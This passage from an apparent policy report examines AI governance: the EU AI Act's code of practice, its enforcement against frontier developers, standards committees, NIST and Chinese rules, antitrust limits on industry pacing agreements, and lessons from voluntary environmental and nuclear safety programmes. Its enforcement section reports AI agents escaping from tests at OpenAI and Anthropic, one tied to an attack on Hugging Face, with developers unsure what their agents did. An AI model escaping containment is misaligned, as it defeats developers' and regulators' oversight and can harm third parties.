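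1. The developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and which of them it will accept, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. For each model, it analyses at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
3. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
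4. It sends the AI Office a report with the test results and the reasons for its decision, normally by the time the model reaches the market.
5. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in 2024 have much the same structure, but under the code a regulator sees the full document and the evidence for each release decision. The developer still defines what counts as acceptable.

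The chapter also requires tests by independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception may prove important, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks.

The chapter replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A cyberattack by a developer's own agents could fall under the five-day limit even if nobody was hurt. California officials, by contrast, decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below their reporting threshold.

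### The legal effect of signing

Some accounts of the code overstate the protection it offers. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, describes companies that follow a code as having a "presumption of conformity". Under the Act, only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give companies that presumption. Article 55(2), which myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces, distinguishes three ways of showing compliance:

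| What the provider follows | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| A harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity, for the duties the standard covers |
| An approved code of practice | The provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published |
| Neither | The provider must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses |

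In a dispute, the Commission would have to presume that a developer that had followed a harmonised standard complied with the duties the standard covered, unless it could show otherwise. A developer that had followed the code could offer this as evidence, but the Commission would not have to presume compliance. The Act also lets the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU through a formal legal act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. That would go further than the existing confirmation that the code is adequate.

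Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code. When it invited providers to sign, it told them this would make its demands more predictable and reduce paperwork. Signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The expectation of smaller fines has a basis in the Act, which requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

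### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission announced 26 early signatories to the voluntary code on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 companies that had signed in full, though it still included most of the leading American developers.

| Position | Companies | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others | Follow the chapters that apply to their models |
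| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | Show by other means that they meet the transparency and copyright duties |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Show by other means that they meet every duty that applies to them |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but considered other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the Chinese companies among the non-signatories as of early 2026, and they are not known to have given reasons for not signing.

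A non-signatory has to explain its own methods to the AI Office. The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing these methods with the code and reporting the gaps. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the office will know less about their methods.

### Whether signing is voluntary

The code is voluntary in the sense that a company can refuse to sign without breaking the law. Meta has refused, with no known penalty. Bertuzzi reports that the US government nevertheless accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

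In the economists' bargaining model, a company accepts a voluntary agreement because it might otherwise face a law. Here the law is already in force, so signing affects only the cost and risk of complying with it. Suppose a developer could comply with the Act equally well by its own methods, but doing so would raise its chance of the maximum fine by one percentage point. If its revenue were €40 billion, the added risk would cost it €12 million on average, probably more than it would save by avoiding the code's paperwork. The average cost would be only €150,000 for a company with revenue of €100 million.

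Signing the code is not always in a company's interest. The Commission fines companies for infringing the Act, not for breaking the code as such, but signing gives officials a detailed list of promises to check. If Meta is right that the code demands more than the Act, signing also means extra work. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that even a very large company may prefer to argue about the Act's shorter text.

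Over time, the code may shape what the AI Office expects of all providers, including those that haven't signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the office, has seen its first requests. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act is less specific, requiring non-signatories to meet the Act's own duties another way.

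Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also blurred the distinction between the Act and the code. In November 2026 she told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but the firm requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the code. If the office treats the code as the standard interpretation of the Act, a company can still decline to sign the code but will find it hard to avoid its requirements.

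Signing the voluntary code reveals little about a company's commitment. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that signatories scored only slightly higher for transparency than non-signatories, and this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

### Negotiating for access to Mythos

Before August 2026 the Commission could not compel a developer to let officials examine a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. British officials gained access that month, but the Commission had to negotiate for it.

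OpenAI gave the EU access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May. Late that month, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides then spent months discussing the type and extent of that access, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported.

According to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to give the EU access, and European officials raised the question with Washington. The US export controls of June then complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained in doubt even after the government lifted the controls.

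On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners had received it and too late to influence the model's original safeguards. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

By then the Commission's enforcement powers had been in force for more than five weeks, yet its spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The prospect of those powers may have helped the talks, but the Commission may have had good reasons not to use them. ENISA wanted to understand a new cyber threat rather than check whether a company complied with the Act. Anthropic could have disputed whether a model available only to selected partners was on the EU market. And if the US government had forbidden access, the company could not have obeyed both that ban and a European order.

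### The first formal requests

Until August the AI Office supervised companies in what Mätzler calls a very cooperative way. An official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) said the office planned to continue a "constructive dialogue" with them afterwards. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, predicted that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years".

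The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, although Mondaq gives the date as the 29th. The office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. This suggests that other companies had avoided such a request by cooperating.

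Their title was "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether they were binding. Under the rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission require documents. In October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients of binding requests.

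The office has since concentrated on the agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer. It found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. They replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

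Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Developers can report only what they know, so the value of a reporting duty depends on how well they monitor their agents.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

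The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

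An investigation would face the difficult legal question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Act exempts research, and some legal experts argue that it does not cover such models. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

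Article 55 partly supports the Commission's position, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The companies can answer that a model has no provider until it reaches the market. That defence would be weaker for a model already on sale in Europe when the developer tested it. If the companies prevailed, the Act would have its largest gap where developers run their newest and least understood models.

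The investigations also carry political risk. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission fears retaliation, it may prefer negotiated promises to fines, even when it has a strong legal case.

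## How standards bodies and joint technical groups are brought in

Legislators wrote the AI Act's requirements in general terms and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For example, a company that sells an AI system for hiring must have a quality management system, but the Act does not fully explain what that involves. The EU has used this approach for many kinds of product since 1985. It brings in engineers who know the technology, but makes the law's timetable depend on the progress of private committees.

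### From the Commission's request to a legal presumption

The European Commission described the process in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has five stages:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular legal requirements and sets a deadline.
2. Experts write a draft in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two organisations founded in June 2021. Commission officials attend and explain the law but do not draft.
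3. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, open the draft to public comment (the "enquiry") and vote on it.
4. The experts revise the draft, the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Following a standard gives a company no legal protection until the fifth stage, when the presumption of conformity begins. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead, though in February it had no plans to do so. Member states and the European Parliament can also object after the reference appears, and the Commission may then withdraw it.

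EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete the process. The Commission had considered using the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but found its concept of risk too different from the Act's. Under ISO's approach, a risk is anything that could affect an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers harm to people's health, safety and rights.

The dates below compare EN 18286 with the risk management standard, which is still a draft. The deadlines come from the committee's presentation to member states, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Digital Policy Alert (2026) records the adoption of EN 18286, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the forecast for the risk management standard.

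| Stage | Quality management | Risk management |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | April 2025 | April 2025 |
| Revised deadline | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Submitted 7 May 2026 |
| Adoption or publication | Adopted 12 July 2026 | Publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| Reference in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | No date yet |

In Germany, the public could comment on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If CEN and CENELEC publish the standard on time and the Commission again needs three months to approve it, companies will have the presumption of conformity from about July 2027.

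### Why the standards were late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the experts began work on requirements that legislators were still negotiating. Committee officials told member states that the standards were the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, described heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He also said that harmonised standards had been late before, and that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. That last problem is probably the hardest to solve, because a committee can write down good practice fairly quickly if engineers already agree on it, but more committee time will not produce a reliable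 test if none has been invented.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed it to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the experts would then deal with the enquiry comments in the standard's next version. A standard could therefore acquire legal force before the experts had dealt with known objections to it.

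The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The committee's chair responded with a plan that took the concerns into account, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

In the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), European Union legislators moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. In the recitals, they cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

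This creates an incentive to stall, because companies that would rather not have the duties also supply many of the people who write the standards. There is no public evidence that anyone stalled on purpose. The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, companies will have the duties without the presumption.

Frontier developers gain little as model providers from this standards work, because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems and not the safety duties for general-purpose models. To meet those duties, developers still rely on the code of practice or their own methods. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give the code general validity through a formal legal act.

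### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies". The Commission replied that it held no official statistics, but cited a March 2025 survey of JTC 21's experts in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half.

Both sides could be right, because a few well-paid engineers who attend every meeting can have more influence than a larger number of people who come when they can. "Independents" may also include consultants with corporate clients, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent. Outsiders cannot check whom an expert works for, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

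Money probably limits participation more than the formal rules do. Four European organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Their experts have the same rights as others in the working groups, and they can attach an opinion to a draft that national bodies see when they vote, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026). The four organisations have no vote of their own. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year from the EU for work on standards of every kind, of which AI is a small part. The Commission acknowledged that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process. DIN charges from €173.40 for the risk management draft, far less than it costs to pay someone to attend meetings for years.

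These organisations do have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the text from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The October 2025 shortcut could reduce that influence because it relies on a small group of already active experts, which is likely to favour organisations that could afford to take part.

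The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This argument is convincing for questions such as how a system should record its operations, but much less so for how much bias or risk is acceptable, where engineers have no special authority.

The complaint also concerned secrecy. The Commission said that data protection and copyright prevented wide publication of the committee's meeting minutes. It also argued that a 2024 court ruling on public access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts, which have no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to them. By then, however, the public can no longer influence the text. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called these "significant issues" in an April 2026 letter about a meeting with the Commission. The European Ombudsman's *How the European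 Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that her decision of 25 November found no maladministration, but that she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST also brings companies together to agree on technical methods, but no law requires them to use the results. Its best-known guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, sorts an organisation's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Members of its AI Consortium sign a research agreement with the agency and contribute expertise, data or tools. Within NIST, CAISI is meant to be industry's main contact for testing and developing best practice.

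Companies take part mainly to learn what government scientists and competitors are working on, and to influence methods that their customers may later ask for. Legislators sometimes add a legal reason. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds and fixes its own violation can defend itself partly by showing that it follows NIST's guidance on generative AI.

NIST can publish guidance much faster than JTC 21 because it does not need the agreement of national standards bodies. Its guidance is also easier to change for political reasons. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. A company that had built its procedures around those parts would have had little say in the decision.

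### China's filing rules and TC260

In China the state directs standards work and controls access to the market. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, brings together officials, research institutes and companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China guides the committee's work and enforces the rules on generative AI.

Since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people has had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Filing works much like licensing, since officials can refuse a filing. The administration had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

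TC260 turned the broad legal requirements into a test. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* of February 2024 lists 31 risks, from political content and discrimination to breaches of privacy. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering them, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignores it will struggle to complete its filing.

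TC260's labelling standard is mandatory. Since September 2025, services have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden markers in the files, in the form the standard specifies.

Chinese companies therefore take part under pressure from both their legal duties and a dominant state. Helping to draft a standard also lets them learn early what officials will demand. Precise pass marks make compliance easy to measure, but they also encourage companies to train their models for the test, especially when the companies write the questions. Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot may say, so a high score provides little evidence about whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

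### Shared measurement between governments

The international network of government AI institutes has the narrower aim of getting the same result when two countries test the same model. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, launched it in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

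Members of the network run joint tests and compare the results. In a pilot, they all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. In a later exercise covering ten languages, they found that safeguards were somewhat weaker, on average, outside English. Standards bodies can use such findings to specify how to run a test. However, the network cannot require a developer to provide a model, and China is not a member.

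### What competition law allows

Open standards committees are slow partly because of the features that keep them lawful. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Under the European Commission's guidelines, joint standard-setting is generally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, and companies remain free not to use the result. Private talks between a few frontier developers lack the protections of open participation and transparency.

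The Frontier Model Forum, which four developers founded in 2023 and two more joined the following year, has dealt with this by keeping to technical subjects. It publishes common practices for testing and managing risks, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement resembles the exchanges that US antitrust agencies approved in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that statement covers technical details of threats and defences but does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

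It is very unlikely to be illegal for one developer to warn another about a new way to break a model's safeguards. An agreement on what score makes a model too dangerous to release is legally riskier because, as aicentral argued in *The “Safety” Cartel*, whoever helps set the threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. An agreement to stop training larger models for six months limits what all the developers produce, which is close to what a cartel does.

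In September 2026, developers asked for antitrust protection for this last kind of agreement. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call the same day. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

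The case for an antitrust exemption is based on free riding, since each developer may be willing to slow down only if the others promise to. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a promise as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing law offers only partial protection. For example, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages, but they can still be sued.

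There is also little official guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and sought comments on a replacement in early 2026. New guidelines would make companies' position clearer, but customers or smaller rivals could still sue.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption doubt that developers need one and question the motive for requesting it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The lawyer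 Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, saw more room for joint work under existing law than the debate suggested.

OpenAI itself weakened the case when its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Kanter's point holds for sharing threats and test methods, and probably for much of the regular contact promised in the September accord, but an agreement to delay models is a harder case. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors how the law should treat such an agreement.

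An exemption for slowing down would also be the easiest to abuse. Developers could pause to protect their lead over smaller rivals or to save money, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish these motives from caution. If Congress did grant the exemption, it would need to limit it to pauses that an official had approved for a stated danger and a fixed period.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, avoids the problem by only letting developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. It would make useful exchanges legally safer, but mostly those that already carry the least legal risk. Congress could address the pace of development more directly by requiring every frontier developer to wait for the same tests, because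 companies would not need an agreement with one another to follow the law.

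## What other industries show about compelled and chosen cooperation

No country yet requires every frontier developer to wait for the same tests, so nobody can observe how they would respond to such a law. Chemical companies, carmakers, nuclear plant operators, hospitals and water agencies have operated under pledges and mandates for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### The 33/50 programme

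In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. A company joined by writing a letter that promised some reduction, however small. It received a certificate and a mention in the EPA's reports, and it could drop out without penalty. About 1,300 companies joined, and total releases reached the 50 per cent target a year early.

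The programme is unusually easy to study because a separate law already required factories to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not their owners had joined. In *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Harrison used these reports to work out how much of the fall in releases the programme could have caused.

| What is counted | Fall in releases by 1995 |
|---|---|
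| Everything since 1988, as in the EPA's headline figure | 55% of the 1988 level |
| Only what happened after 1990 | 47% of the 1990 level |
| Only the part that came from participants | 32% of the 1990 level |
| Only what participants did beyond the non-participants' rate | 11% of the 1990 level |

The bottom row comes from comparing participants with non-participants. Between 1990 and 1995, participants cut their releases by 55 per cent and non-participants by 36 per cent. If participants would otherwise have matched the non-participants, the programme accounts for the difference of 19 percentage points. Participants produced a little under 60 per cent of all releases in 1990, so their extra reduction amounts to 11 per cent of that year's total.

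Even 11 per cent is probably too high, because of the selection effect. Companies that already planned to cut their releases, perhaps because of bad publicity or a new regulation, had the most reason to join, since they could get a certificate for work they were going to do anyway. They would have outperformed the non-participants without the programme. An international treaty to protect the ozone layer also covered two of the 17 chemicals, and those two accounted for 27 per cent of the reductions after 1990.

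Comparing participants with non-participants could instead understate the programme's effect, if the programme frightened non-participants into cutting their releases too. Harrison considers this possible, but points out that companies were making deep cuts before the programme existed.

### The dispute over what 33/50 achieved

Economists have tried to remove the selection effect by finding something that made companies more likely to join but did not otherwise affect their pollution. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) explains that they usually use early invitations from the EPA, which invited the 600 largest emitters first. Companies invited early were more likely to take part, so researchers can use the invitations to estimate the effect of joining, provided they also account for how large emitters may have behaved differently anyway.

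Studies disagree about whether the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program reduced releases. Madhu Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, examined the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993 and concluded that taking part led to a significant fall in releases. Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at 19 industry groups up to 1995 and attributed the fall to an independent trend. Bi and Madhu Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, used data on individual factories and found that participants reduced their releases faster, although the effect looked weaker in data on whole companies.

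Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined the program. Only 126 of the factories had made their own commitment, and a factory gained little by making one because its parent company received the credit either way. The commitments had no significant effect on releases.

The raw figures in that study suggest one reason why the dispute has lasted. Among the publicly traded companies that Vidovic and Khanna analysed, participants cut their releases by 42.4 per cent after 1991 and non-participants by 43.6 per cent. Among all the companies in the EPA's records, participants cut theirs by 41.8 per cent and non-participants by 30.4 per cent. Researchers need financial data to correct for selection, and these data are easiest to get for publicly traded companies, where participants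 had not made larger cuts than non-participants even before the correction.

Innes and Sam (2008) found that regulators rewarded participants with lighter scrutiny, and that pollution fell. Some participants may have joined for this reward as well as the certificate. If so, the programme worked partly because companies faced inspections and fines under other laws.

McGuire and colleagues followed about 12,000 factories until 2013 to see what remained after the EPA ended the programme in 1995. While the programme ran, participants became more likely to prevent pollution at source and to recycle or treat it afterwards. After it ended, only the recycling and treatment lasted, with a shift towards treatment, the EPA's least preferred method. Companies kept the equipment they had installed but stopped looking for ways to produce less waste.

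### A law that only required disclosure

Canada's National Pollutant Release Inventory, which began in 1993, requires factories to report their releases but not to reduce them. Publicity is meant to shame companies into acting, which is also much of the reasoning behind disclosure laws for AI. Among factories that reported every year, on-site releases had fallen by 37 per cent by 1998, and some commentators concluded that disclosure works better than regulation.

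Harrison and a colleague then excluded from the data the pulp and paper industry, which had faced new pollution limits, and a single Quebec factory that had changed its process after the authorities took enforcement action. Releases from the remaining factories had risen by 7 per cent. Disclosure may have done some good, since releases might have risen further without the inventory, but most of the fall came from ordinary regulation.

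### Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989 to win back the public's trust after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own pollution targets and graded its own progress. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

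King and Lenox followed about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 to 160 were members of the association. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the association's protection. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry sped up, while members kept roughly their earlier pace.

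The finding that Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members is less secure than the finding that they improved no faster. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Although members were slower to improve, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Responsible Care may have helped indirectly by turning the public's attention to companies outside it.

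Later studies with more data found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) corrected for selection in a sample of 3,278 plants and found that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable ones. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method and found that membership made accidents roughly two-thirds less likely. A plausible explanation is that the codes worked where they helped companies do something already in their interest. An explosion destroys the owner's plant and kills its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

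### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than the 1995 average of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission had made clear that it would propose a law if the industry failed, so the agreement is close to the economists' model of bargaining under a threat.

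The industry reached its interim target for 2003 and then fell behind. By 2008 the average new car in the EU emitted about 154 grams, so manufacturers had delivered some 70 per cent of the promised cut. One weakness was that ACEA had promised an average for the whole group, with no target for each company. Fiat, which sold mostly small cars, came close to 140 grams, while makers of large cars stayed far above it and paid no penalty.

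The Commission announced in 2007 that it would legislate, and in 2009 the EU adopted a regulation requiring an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target based on the weight of its cars. The fines rose steeply with the size of the excess. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by 4 grams would owe €140 per car, or €140 million.

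The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and to about 120 in 2015. Official emissions fell by roughly 2.5 grams a year under the voluntary agreement and by almost 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015. Higher fuel prices, the recession and new car taxes account for some of the acceleration, so it was not all due to the regulation.

Much of the improvement also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with the fuel drivers used and found that real emissions exceeded official ones by less than 10 per cent in 2001 but by about 40 per cent in 2015. On those numbers, an official fall of about 30 per cent was a real fall of roughly 10 per cent. Manufacturers had learned to prepare cars for the test, and fines based on the result gave them more reason to do so.

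### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another accident might have led the public to demand the closure of every reactor in the country, so each operator had a stake in how well the others ran their plants. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a commercial reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO works.

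INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A team that includes engineers on loan from other plants spends around two weeks watching operators at work, interviewing staff and reading records, then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, which encourages staff to speak openly, but reviews them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. There, an executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who understand the rating and who could suffer from the next accident.

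Insurance gives nuclear operators a financial reason to heed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Federal rules require operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident, and most buy this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly. The insurer expects its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. No statute requires operators to join INPO, but an operator that stayed out would struggle to insure its reactor.

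The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs both with its power to close a plant. Rees called it a "gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, by 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the peer pressure depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. While it was shut, INPO sent a damning assessment to the owner's board. The board acted on it, and the company's top executives left.

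US reactors ran at under 60 per cent of their capacity in 1980 and at almost 90 per cent by 2000, while serious safety events became much rarer. It is hard to say how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed. Every operator joined, which rules out selection effects but leaves no non-members for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and owners earned more from plants that ran without interruption.

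Peer inspections can miss serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant during the years when the damage was building up.

### Networks that a law creates

In public services, governments often order organisations such as hospitals and local agencies to work together. Charo Rodríguez and colleagues (2007) followed Canadian health organisations that a public authority had told to collaborate, and examined how formal rules, incentives and shared values were used to bring this about. Differences in power and interests affected how well each of these worked, so the organisations still had to negotiate after the order.

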